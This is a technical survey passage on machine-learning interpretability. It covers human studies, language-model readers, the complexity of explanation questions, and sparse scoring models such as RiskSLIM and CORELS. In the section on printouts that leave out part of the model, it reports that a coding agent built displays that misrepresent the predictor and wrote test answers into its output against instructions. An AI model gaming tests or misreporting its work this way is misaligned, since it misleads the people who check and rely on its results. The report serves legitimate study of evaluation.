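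The researchers wrote the rules by hand and made them harder in three ways: they added lines or lengthened the outcomes, repeated the same conditions in more of the rules, and introduced new concepts that each stand for a combination of conditions. For example, a clinic could define an "unreliable" patient as one who has missed an appointment or cancelled late twice, and then use the word in its other rules. This makes the rules shorter, but a reader has one more thing to learn and look up.

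New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, and the pattern was similar across the tasks and both kinds of alien. An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that adding lines slowed people much more than repeating conditions did. Two decision sets with the same number of words can therefore take different amounts of effort, and designers can help readers more by limiting new definitions than by avoiding repeated conditions.

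This may help explain why small neural networks feel harder than their step counts suggest, since a hidden unit is like a new concept without a name. This is a guess, because the alien experiments didn't include hidden units, but it points to a difference between classes that a count of multiplications and additions would miss.

New concepts don't always slow people down. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work through logic programs faster, when they could recognise what the concepts meant. "Grandparent" is easier to use than "parent of a parent" if you already know the word. The alien concepts were new to everyone, so participants had to learn them from scratch.

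Lage and colleagues cite studies by Allahyari and Lavesson and by Elomaa which found that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Slack and colleagues describe Allahyari and Lavesson's study as measuring how understandable the models seemed, so it may be better evidence of people's preferences than of their ability to run the models. Lage and colleagues also cite a study by Kulesza and others in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked.

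A plausible reason for such results is that extra length can help when it saves the reader from working something out. Writing out the conditions that a rule list leaves implicit makes it longer, but lets a person read each rule separately. In an experiment that Lage and colleagues cite, people described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists.

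### A language model as the reader

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some researchers now use language models instead. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses them this way thousands of times. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, designs new kinds of predictive model that are meant to be both accurate and easy for another language model to read. In most of the experiments, the model reading them was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

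A test begins with artificial data from a known formula, such as three times the first feature plus twice the second, with some noise and a third feature that has no effect. The system fits a model to the data and prints it as text. In one example, the printed prediction is 2.98 times the first feature, plus 1.97 times the second, plus 0.03 times the third, plus 0.01. The language model reads this text and is asked, for instance, what the fitted model predicts when the first feature is 2 and the others are 0. The correct answer is 5.97, and the test allows a small margin of error.

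In 80 of the 200 tests, the reader must work out predictions, some of them for curved or branching functions. The rest cover which features matter, how changing a feature would affect the result, what input would produce a given output, and the overall shape of the model, so a score measures more than simulatability. In the example above, GPT-4o passed three of the four questions shown but failed to work backwards from an output to an input, although the equation contains everything needed.

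The coding agent could see the results of 43 tests while it worked. Singh and colleagues held back the other 157 to check whether the models were really readable. Standard models got the following scores on the held-back tests.

| Model | Share of 157 tests passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 69% |
| Small decision tree (at most 8 leaves) | 66% |
| Explainable boosting machine (adds up a learned curve for each feature) | 49% |
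| TabPFN (a large neural network for tables of data) | 17% |

The order matches the usual view of which classes are interpretable, partly because of what each model's printed text includes. A linear regression's text lists all its weights. For some other models, the text contains only something like a ranking of the most important features, which isn't enough to calculate a prediction. When Singh and colleagues gave the 43 development tests to GPT-5.4, a newer language model, the boosting machine and TabPFN scored about zero, while small trees did better than before. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text didn't contain the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was occasionally right. A neural network's score of zero under these conditions reflects what was left out of its text, so it doesn't show how well a language model would do with a small network whose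 weights were all on the page.

The tests also give mixed evidence about size. On the development tests, the language model passed 90% of the time when the prediction was simple, but only 24% of the time when twelve features all contributed. On the held-back tests, it passed 90% of those with seven to nine active features and 29% of those with a linear formula in two to four. These figures pool hundreds of different models, and the questions vary in other ways, so they don't show how difficulty changes with the number of features. The stronger evidence about size comes from what the coding agents built. They often strictly limited the length of the printed text, for example by allowing only a few features or two levels of questions, which kept it short enough for the reader to work through.

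### Printouts that leave out part of the model

A model's printed text doesn't always match the function that makes its predictions. Singh and colleagues examined ten of the best new models and found that in eight, the coding agent had designed the display separately from the predictor. One of them, HingeEBM, predicts in two stages. The first fits a set of bent lines, and the second may add an explainable boosting machine to correct the remaining errors. The printed text leaves out the second stage, replaces each bent line with a straight one, and carries the heading of ridge regression, a standard linear method.

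Singh and colleagues show what this model prints for an example in which the true effect of the third feature bends at zero, with a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. The printed equation has a single slope of about 1.54 for that feature and an intercept of about −0.12.

| Third feature | True value, without noise | Result from the printed equation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.95 |
| −2 | −0.6 | −3.19 |

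The printed equation works well for positive values but is far off at −2. The hidden part of the model captures the bend, so the real prediction should be close to −0.6. Someone who carried out every printed step correctly would get the wrong answer and could not tell from the text that it was wrong.

HingeEBM nevertheless passed 71% of the held-back tests. A tree with four leaves, small enough to print in full, got the same score. The tests allow some error, and HingeEBM adds its hidden stage only when the printed equation leaves enough to correct, so on data from a simple formula the equation may be nearly the whole model. The tree was much less accurate on real data, so a builder might prefer HingeEBM. But only the tree meets the definition of simulatability, because a reader cannot carry out calculations that HingeEBM doesn't print.

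The cheating was more open in some of the new models, whose printed text contained the answers to the development tests, although the coding agent's instructions had forbidden this. Their scores fell sharply on held-back tests, which the agent hadn't seen. Held-back tests expose this kind of cheating, but they didn't expose the missing stage in HingeEBM.

A lawyer who received a printout like this for a client's risk score would be checking the wrong function. The remedy is to run the printed version on several inputs, including extreme ones, and compare the results with the software's. A single clear mismatch proves that something is missing. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a check that used only positive values of the third feature would have found no mismatch.

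### Answering without the explanation

Language models can also score well without any explanation, as they did when Poché and colleagues had them predict the outputs of text classifiers. The scores hardly changed when the researchers added 20 examples of the classifier's behaviour and three kinds of explanation: lists of concepts the classifier seemed to use, words that had influenced it, and written justifications. Three of the four language models gained a little from explanations, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with them.

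This is probably because the language models were solving the original task themselves. If a film review is plainly positive, a language model can answer "positive" without working out what the classifier would do. One comparison strongly supports this. A classifier labelled people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from their biographies. One method explained "dentist" with terms such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed academic terms such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist". The first explanation is more informative about dentists, yet the language model had the same average score of 71.2% with both.

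Telling the language model to copy the classifier, even where it would disagree, generally made its scores worse. Explanations helped most on difficult tasks, such as deciding whether a short text expressed anger or annoyance, because the language model couldn't rely on knowing the right answer.

One fix is to hide the names of the classes, so that "dentist" becomes "Class 0" and the language model has to learn what each class is from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another loophole. They invented an explanation that gives only the hidden name of the predicted class, and it beat every real method. It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it lets the language model go back to solving the task itself.

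Poché and colleagues caution that their results fit the idea that language models mostly don't use the explanations, but don't prove it. They tested models with at most 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, which are weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might use the explanation more, or it might be even better at solving the task without one.

The tests by Singh and colleagues avoid this shortcut because the features have names like x0 and the data come from an invented formula, so knowledge about dentists or film reviews would not help. Tests like these are better for finding out whether a reader can use a model's parameters, provided the tester also checks that the printed parameters are the real ones.

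Neither study tested people, and Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their scores reflect what humans can read. A language model can keep a table of forty thresholds in view while it answers, whereas a person may get bored or lose their place on the worksheet. The model's success with a long printout is therefore poor evidence that a nurse could use it. Its failures may not apply to people either, since a person with a calculator can easily do some sums that GPT-4o got wrong.

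People may well answer from general knowledge too, since the students in Hase and Bansal's study also beat chance with only examples to go on. An experiment would have to give both groups the same material to show whether the students would ignore a good explanation as readily as the language models did. Slack and colleagues have published their code and full results, so anyone could give their worksheets to a current language model and see whether it fails on the same models as the 930 people did.

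## Does model class matter for questions that go beyond running the model?

Answering a what-if question about one particular change only takes another run of the model with the changed input. Running a model is easy in every class, judged by how the work grows with size. A linear model or an ordinary neural network uses each weight once, k-nearest neighbours goes through each stored example once, and a tree uses a single path. If the classes differ in some way that size doesn't explain, the difference should show up in questions that one run can't answer. For example, a lawyer might ask which facts in a client's record were enough to produce the score, or what is the smallest change to the record that would lower it.

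### Three questions about one prediction

Suppose the clinic records three yes-or-no facts about each patient: whether they missed an appointment in the past year, whether they booked more than 14 days ahead, and whether they have agreed to calls. It phones patients who have agreed to calls and who missed an appointment, booked more than 14 days ahead, or both. The rule comes from an abstract example in Barceló and colleagues' work on nearest neighbours.

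A linear model can represent this rule with a weight of 2 for agreeing to calls, 1 for each of the other answers and an intercept of −2.5. A tree can represent it by splitting on calls first, then missed appointments, then the wait.

Take a patient whose answers are all no. The clinic doesn't phone, and someone might ask three further questions.

- **What is the smallest change that would flip the prediction?** Two answers have to change. The patient would have to agree to calls and either miss an appointment or book further ahead.
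- **What is the smallest sufficient reason?** A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. "Hasn't agreed to calls" is enough by itself. "Missed no appointments and booked at most 14 days ahead" is also sufficient, and neither half is enough alone, but it uses two facts instead of one.
- **How many completions of a partial input get a given answer?** If the clinic knows only that a new patient has agreed to calls, there are four possible combinations of the other two answers. The clinic phones in three of them, or 75% of the time if all four are equally likely.

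With three yes-or-no features, anyone can answer these questions by listing all eight possible patients. With 30 features there are more than a billion, too many to list, so a person can answer the questions only if the model's structure offers a shortcut.

### Which questions stay manageable as models grow

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some procedure solves it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. By this standard, running GPT-2 small is easy, even though a person would need 79 years to compute one token by hand.

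A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists. A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one, and is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

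Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these categories to compare model classes whose features and predictions are all yes-or-no. They proposed that, for a given question, one class is more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier category for that class. Their decision diagrams include trees, but also allow branches to rejoin.

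| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The coNP-complete problems are the complements of the NP-complete ones, so a counterexample is easy to check but may be hard to find. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution is as hard as solving a coNP-complete problem.

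Linear models do well on the first three questions because a person can rank the features by how much they matter for this patient. The patient with three no answers has a total of −2.5. Agreeing to calls would add 2, and each of the other changes would add 1. Making the largest change first raises the total to −0.5, and a second change raises it to 0.5, so at least two answers must change to change the decision. The same ranking also gives the smallest sufficient reason, which is that the patient hasn't agreed to calls. The other two answers can add at most 1 each, which brings the total only to −0.5, so the clinic still doesn't phone.

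In a tree, someone can find the smallest change by counting, for each "phone" leaf, how many of the patient's answers would have to change to reach it. Counting completions is also simple. Each possible patient ends up at exactly one leaf, so the totals for the leaves can be added without counting anyone twice. In the clinic's tree, one "phone" leaf covers two possible patients and the other covers one, so the clinic phones three of the eight.

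A linear model has no such list of separate cases. Counting completions means finding how many combinations of weights add up to more than a threshold, and if the weights are long, irregular numbers, almost every combination may have a different total. Small whole numbers are much easier because many combinations share a total. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the totals from 0 to 4 occur 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 times, and the clinic phones the three patients with a total of 3 or 4. Barceló and colleagues prove that this kind of tally works in general, so counting is manageable for point scores like the PSA. They also show that a fast procedure can approximate the count for long weights, but neither method works for neural networks.

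Questions that go beyond running the model are hard for networks because a network's units can act as the parts of a logic circuit. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a unit that computes 1 − x turns true into false and false into true. Another unit can add five inputs, subtract 4 and replace a negative total with 0, so that it gives 1 only if all five inputs are 1. A question about networks can therefore encode any logic puzzle, however difficult.

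These results fit the common view that networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models, although exact counting is equally hard for networks and linear models. The results don't show whether trees or linear models are more interpretable, since finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees.

However, the comparison measures each model against its own size, which favors trees. In the earlier example of a majority of 21 answers, the tree had 705,432 leaves and the linear model had 22 numbers. Counting how many of the possible patients who say yes to the first question get a call means adding up the relevant leaves among the 352,716 on that branch of the tree. With the linear model, a tally of totals takes 200 additions. Counting is classed as easy for trees and hard for linear models in general, but here it is far quicker with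 the linear model, because the tree's size already includes most of the work of listing the cases.

### Shallow and deep networks

The categories in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, which treats one quantity, here the number of answers that may change, separately from the rest of the problem's size. This gives finer levels of difficulty for the smallest-change problem, and deeper networks can reach higher levels.

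They prove, for example, that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 36. More generally, networks with 3t + 3 layers are more interpretable than networks with 9t + 27, for any positive whole number t. The proof requires weights without too many digits, and assumes that the levels are different, which researchers believe but haven't proved. The result doesn't show whether a 6-layer network is more interpretable than a 7-layer one, or that any particular deep network is hard to explain.

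### Why a tree's path can be longer than its reason

A path through a tree is always a sufficient reason for its prediction, but it may include unnecessary conditions, as in the clinic's original tree. Suppose a different clinic phones anyone with at least one of five warning signs. Its tree checks the signs in turn and stops at the first yes. A patient who has only the fifth sign gets the path "no, no, no, no, yes". The fifth sign alone is enough for the call, so the other four conditions are redundant.

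Changing the order of the questions only changes which patient has this problem. The path to not phoning someone has to check that all five signs are absent, so one sign must come last on that path. A patient with only that sign follows a path with five conditions, but the reason for phoning them has only one. With 100 signs, the path would have 100 conditions and the reason would still have one.

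Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that even the smallest possible tree for a task can contain redundant conditions. They also found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks, trees produced by learning programs, and trees that were provably optimal for their size and accuracy. Only a very restricted set of functions has trees without redundancy. They conclude that people shouldn't call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. They warn that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

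A computer can remove the redundancy in polynomial time. It drops one condition from the path, checks whether the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with a different prediction, and restores the condition if they don't. It then repeats this with the next condition. Each check may involve the whole tree, so the work depends on the size of the stored tree. In the tree with a million questions, a lawyer could follow a client's path in a few minutes but might need months to trim it by hand.

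Trimming gives a reason that can't be cut further, but a shorter one may exist elsewhere in the tree. Suppose the first clinic's tree asked about missed appointments, then the wait, then calls. The patient with three no answers would reach a "don't phone" leaf after two questions. Neither answer can be dropped, but the patient also hasn't agreed to calls, which is a shorter reason that isn't on the path. To find the smallest reason, a computer may have to try combinations of features from all over the tree, which is why the problem is NP-complete even for a single tree.

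If someone only wants reasons that use at most three features, trying them all may be practical. With 30 features, there are 4,525 sets of one, two or three, and a computer can check each one quickly.

Many people would also accept a reason that holds most of the time, such as one that gives the same prediction for 95% of completions. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report that this relaxation makes the problem harder for trees. Even finding a reason with nothing left to drop becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. This is because adding a fact can weaken a reason. Suppose a patient has agreed to calls but answered no to the other two questions, so the clinic doesn't phone. If nothing is known about a patient, the clinic doesn't phone in five of eight cases, or 62.5%. Knowing only that the patient agreed to calls lowers this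 to 25%. Dropping facts one at a time can therefore stop before reaching a shorter reason that works.

Bassan and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears for explanations of a whole model. These explanations are measured by how well a set of features determines the prediction, averaged over all inputs, and adding a feature never lowers that average. If the features are independent, a computer can find an irreducible set for a tree in polynomial time.

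### Votes among trees and linear models

A random forest loses the advantages of a single tree because it decides by majority vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show, partly from earlier proofs, that all four questions in the table are as hard for forests as for neural networks. The same is true of linear models combined by vote.

Making the trees smaller doesn't help. Suppose each of 1,000 trees asks at most three questions and checks a simple condition on the answers, such as whether at least one is yes. If we add 999 trees that always output no, the forest's majority vote is yes only if all 1,000 conditions hold. Finding an input that satisfies many overlapping conditions of this kind is a classic NP-complete problem.

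Using fewer trees does help. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) describes how to merge a forest into one tree. A computer attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, repeats this for each remaining tree, then labels each final leaf with the majority vote along its path. Three trees with eight leaves each become one tree with at most 512 leaves, for which the smallest change is easy to find. Ten such trees could need more than a billion leaves. For any fixed number of trees, every question except finding the smallest sufficient reason can be answered in polynomial time, but the polynomial's exponent grows with the number of trees.

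By contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that combining just two linear models makes finding the smallest change NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason coNP-complete. The proof uses the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to an exact target. One linear model can test whether a total is at least the target, and the other whether it is at most the target, so both tests pass only when the total equals it. With five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason reaches the same complexity level as for neural networks. Counting is already hard with one linear model.

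This result may matter less for linear models in practice, because the exact-target problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If two models use small whole-number points, a computer can tally the pairs of totals the same way it tallies totals for one model. The result would therefore have little effect on a court that combined two point scores.

Bassan and colleagues advise people who need explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This can also help someone running the forest by hand, who has to follow a path through every tree. Three trees with ten levels take at most 30 comparisons, whereas 100 trees with three levels take up to 300. But the few deep trees may contain many more comparisons in total, which makes them harder to read in full.

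### Additive models and sets of rules

An additive model works like a linear model, but replaces each feature's weight with a curve that gives the contribution of each value of that feature. A person who has the curves on paper can run the model by reading one number off each curve and adding the numbers up.

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that how hard it is to explain an additive model depends on what values its features can take. If each feature has only a few possible values, a computer can list every contribution in a table and rank them as it would for a linear model. Finding the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason then takes polynomial time, whatever produced the curves.

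With continuous features, the difficulty depends on the type of curve. Smooth curves made from simple polynomial pieces remain easy to analyze, because algebra gives their highest and lowest points. If a small neural network or a vote among trees produces each curve, finding its highest point may be hard, and finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete.

However, checking whether a feature can ever change the prediction is harder with yes-or-no features than with continuous features and smooth curves. With yes-or-no features, an additive model is a linear model. Suppose its weights are 10, 20, 40 and 3 and its intercept is −25. The first three features always add up to a multiple of ten. The fourth could change the prediction only if that sum were more than 22 but no more than 25, so it never does, even though its weight isn't zero. In general, finding out whether a total can fall into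 such a gap is coNP-complete. Bassan and colleagues show that the check takes polynomial time for smooth curves and continuous features. The total can then take every value between its minimum and maximum, so a computer needs to look only at those two values.

Some questions are also harder to answer for rules than for a single tree. Ordyniak and colleagues compared trees with rule lists and decision sets on two problems: finding the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, and finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. Both take polynomial time for a single tree, but are hard for rule lists and decision sets, even if no rule has more than a fixed number of conditions.

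The difference arises because a rule set doesn't spell out every combination of facts. Suppose a clinic phones a patient whenever at least one rule in a set applies, and phones nobody else. To check that certain facts are sufficient for a call, someone has to show that every patient with those facts meets at least one rule. There may be several ways to fail each rule, and a combination of facts that fails one can meet another. A tree avoids this problem by giving every combination its own path, which can make it much longer than the rules.

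Ordyniak and colleagues then asked which limits on size make the questions manageable again. Under their strict standard, any faster-than-polynomial growth in computation could depend only on the limited quantities, and the rest of the work had to be polynomial with a fixed exponent.

| Model | Limits that make all their explanation questions manageable |
|---|---|
| One rule list or decision set | The number of rules |
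| A vote among trees | The number of trees and the size of each tree |
| A vote among rule lists or decision sets | The number of models and the number of rules in each |

To find the smallest set of changes to a patient's answers that would flip a rule list's prediction, it is also enough to limit both the length of the rules and the number of changes. The procedure picks a rule that would give the opposite prediction and changes the patient's answers to fit it. If an earlier rule still applies, it tries changing each of the answers that rule uses in turn. With three conditions per rule and at most four changes, the procedure explores at most 81 branches for each rule it picks, however many features there are.

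### Nearest neighbours and the choice of distance

For k-nearest neighbours, the answers depend on how the method measures distance. Barceló and colleagues compared straight-line distance, which adds up squared differences, with the sum of absolute differences and the number of yes-or-no features that differ.

| Distance | Smallest change | Checking a sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason |
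|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Sum of differences | NP-complete | Polynomial time if k = 1, coNP-complete if k is 3 or more | NP-complete if k = 1, at least as hard if k is 3 or more |
| Number of differing answers | NP-complete | Polynomial time if k = 1, coNP-complete if k is 3 or more | NP-complete if k = 1, Σ₂ᵖ-complete if k is 3 or more |

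The choice of distance hardly affects someone running the method by hand, though adding up plain differences is slightly quicker because there is nothing to square. With straight-line distance, the points equally far from two stored examples form a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more features. The region that gets a particular prediction therefore has flat sides, and standard methods can find its closest point. With the sum of differences, the boundaries bend, and finding the smallest change to an input that gets a particular prediction is NP-complete even with only two stored examples, as long as there are many features.

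The clinic's six past patients show how a straight boundary helps. Today's patient booked 20 days ahead and has missed two appointments. With k = 1, the prediction depends only on the closest past patient, who is patient 2, and patient 2 came. For someone with two missed appointments, the boundary between patient 2 and patient 3, who didn't come, is at 25 days. If today's patient had booked 26 days ahead, patient 3 would have been closer and the clinic would have phoned.

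With straight-line distance, finding the smallest change is easy only if k is fixed, because the procedure may have to consider every group of stored examples that could be the k nearest. If k grows with the data, as in the square-root rule of thumb, the problem becomes NP-complete too.

The handwritten 4 that becomes a 9 when 13 of its 784 black-and-white pixels change is an example of the third kind of distance. The model in that example stores only 4s and 9s. Although the problem is NP-complete, Barceló and colleagues report that general-purpose solvers on a 2020 laptop can find explanations in under two minutes for data with hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples.

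### What worst-case results say about small models

NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows as models get larger, so a particular large model may still be easy to explain, as the digits were. It also doesn't measure the difficulty of explaining a model of fixed size. With three yes-or-no features, a person can answer every question in this section from a table of the model's eight predictions, whether the model is a tree or a neural network.

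The results also measure work done by computers. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability concern people, and they don't claim that their own definition is the right one. They use it to test whether common beliefs about model classes match a formal measure, and note that the ranking of classes depends on which questions one asks. In their theory, a single what-if question is equally easy for every class, but people in Slack and colleagues' experiment did much worse on such questions with a network than with a tree.

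Model class can still matter at sizes a person can handle. Suppose a linear model and a network with three hidden units each use ten yes-or-no features, and in both cases the smallest change that flips the prediction involves two answers. One run takes 21 steps for the linear model and 70 for the network, so at ten seconds a step a person can run either in under 12 minutes.

With the linear model, the person can find the smallest change by running it once, picking out the two most influential answers and adding their effects, which takes about seven minutes. With the network, the obvious method is to try all 10 single changes and then up to 45 pairs, which could take 3,850 steps, or nearly 11 hours.

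## How small can a model be made before it predicts worse?

Builders usually control a model's size by adding a penalty for size during training, which then minimizes the sum of that penalty and a measure of the model's errors. A large penalty produces a small model that makes more errors on the training data. It doesn't always make more errors on new cases, because a large model may fit chance patterns in the training data.

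### Removing weights with the lasso

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, applies this idea to linear models. It chooses the weights b<sub>j</sub> that minimise

(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>0</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> b<sub>j</sub>x<sub>ij</sub>)² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |b<sub>j</sub>|

The first part is the average squared error over n training examples, where y<sub>i</sub> is the true value for example i, x<sub>ij</sub> is its value on feature j and b<sub>0</sub> is the intercept. The second part adds up the absolute values of the weights and multiplies the sum by λ, which sets how heavily the weights are penalized.

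This penalty sets some weights to exactly zero, so a person can skip those features. In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so each weight can be found separately. If the best weight without a penalty is 0.3 and λ is 1, the lasso minimises (b − 0.3)² + |b|. Moving b from zero towards 0.3 reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty, so the weight stays at zero. A penalty on the square of the weight would only shrink it to 0.15, and the person would still have to multiply by it.

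The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps. With the same penalty, a weight of 1.5 becomes 1, which may make predictions worse even if the lasso has removed only useless features. Builders can avoid this by using the lasso to choose features and then refitting the weights without the penalty.

### Scores with small whole numbers

The lasso gives a person fewer multiplications to do, but the remaining weights are still awkward decimals. A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, like the points in the lawyer's table. People often build one by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, but Rudin (2018) warns in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the result tends to be inaccurate.

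Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best whole-number points, from −10 to 10, for each feature. It minimises the usual error measure for logistic regression plus λ times the number of features with nonzero points. Ten features allow about 17 trillion possible sets of points. RiskSLIM rules out large groups of these at once instead of trying each one, and Rudin reports that it can find the best set, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of features. A medical collaborator had earlier spent months trying to build a scoring system by adding, removing and rounding variables by hand.

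One scoring system from RiskSLIM estimates the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. It has five terms.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
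| Risk | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Suppose a man leaves prison at 24 with three prior arrests, none for violating a local ordinance. He gets one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for his age. His total is 2, so his estimated risk is 73%. The second table lists the risk for each total, so the reader doesn't have to compute an exponential, and the calculation takes less than a minute.

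If he had left prison after his 25th birthday, his estimated risk would have been 50%. Nobody's real risk falls by 23 percentage points in a day. A larger model, with more terms or a curve, could lower the estimate gradually with age.

### Trading errors against leaves

The natural measure of a decision tree's size is its number of leaves. An optimal sparse tree minimises the share of training examples it gets wrong plus a penalty of λ for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

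| Tree | Training errors | Total cost if λ = 0.01 | Total cost if λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 30% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 8 leaves | 27% | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 20 leaves | 25% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The clinic gets a tree with four leaves under the higher penalty per leaf and one with eight under the lower penalty. Someone has to choose the penalty, and that choice determines how much accuracy the clinic gives up.

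Standard training methods for trees don't solve this problem. They are greedy, meaning they pick the question that helps most at each step, then repeat this on each branch. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two facts is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Checking either fact alone doesn't help, so a greedy method may not start with either, although a tree that checks both is always right. Rudin says that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

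Finding the best tree or rule list is computationally hard in general, but it can be practical for real datasets. CORELS, the program that Angelino and colleagues used for their Florida rule list, uses theorems to rule out most possible lists without checking them. According to Rudin, it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

### The rule list and COMPAS

These methods matter more if small models can be nearly as accurate as large ones. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin argues that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and large collections of trees often predict no better than logistic regression or a short rule list.

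Rudin's best-known example compares the Florida rule list with COMPAS, the commercial risk score from the *Loomis* case. The list uses only age, sex and prior offences. Rudin reports that in Broward County the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

Dressel and Farid published a similar comparison in 2018, using the same county's records. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a linear model that used only age and number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time.

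Rudin also argues that long questionnaires lead to mistakes. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and if staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. The figure would be about 3% for the rule list, which uses three facts. But the company that sells COMPAS replied to Dressel and Farid that its risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the questionnaire concerns a defendant's needs. If so, only about 6% of risk scores would be based on a wrong entry.

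The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence about size. The rule list was trained on records from the same county as the test cases, while COMPAS is a general product for courts across the country. COMPAS may not be a large model either. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. A tie with COMPAS therefore shows that courts could replace a secret score with a public one with little loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how a short list would compare with the best large model.

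Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from reading its models and correcting the problems it found in the data than from switching algorithms, and its most accurate models were sparse. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and Rudin reports that such models predicted as well as the black boxes.

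These examples come largely from Rudin's own work, and Rudin may have been more likely to take on problems that suit small models. They still show that a large model isn't always necessary, which is all Rudin's claim requires. Rudin proposes that companies should have to report how well an interpretable model does before they sell a black box for high-stakes decisions. A builder could make the same comparison without believing that the small model will usually be the better choice.

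### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate small models in many fields, even if the world isn't simple. A finite dataset isn't enough to identify a single best model. If a model is right on 67% of 1,000 test cases, chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Many other models will score within that range, even if their predictions for individual people differ. Rudin calls the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

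If the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler function can imitate closely, and that function may be accurate enough to belong to the set too. Rudin's indirect evidence that such sets are often large is that very different methods, including random forests and neural networks, often perform similarly on the same data.

This argument is about what is likely, and Rudin presents it as a theory that needs testing. It also leaves open which class the small model will belong to. A linear model with 22 numbers computes the majority of 21 answers exactly, but someone who searched only among small trees might conclude that the task needs a large model. The argument fails when a large model is far more accurate than every small one, because the set then contains no small model.

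If many models are equally accurate, a small change in the training data may also produce a completely different tree. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because an expert can choose the tree that makes most sense, but acknowledges that other researchers disagree. The advantage is less obvious for a defendant, whose prediction may depend on which model is chosen. For a 45-year-old with four prior arrests, the Florida rule list predicts another arrest because the person has more than three priors, while the scoring system gives a total of 0 and a risk of 27%. These two models learned from different records and cover different periods, so they needn't agree, but two equally accurate models trained on the same records could also disagree about a person.

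### Interpretable models on 216 datasets

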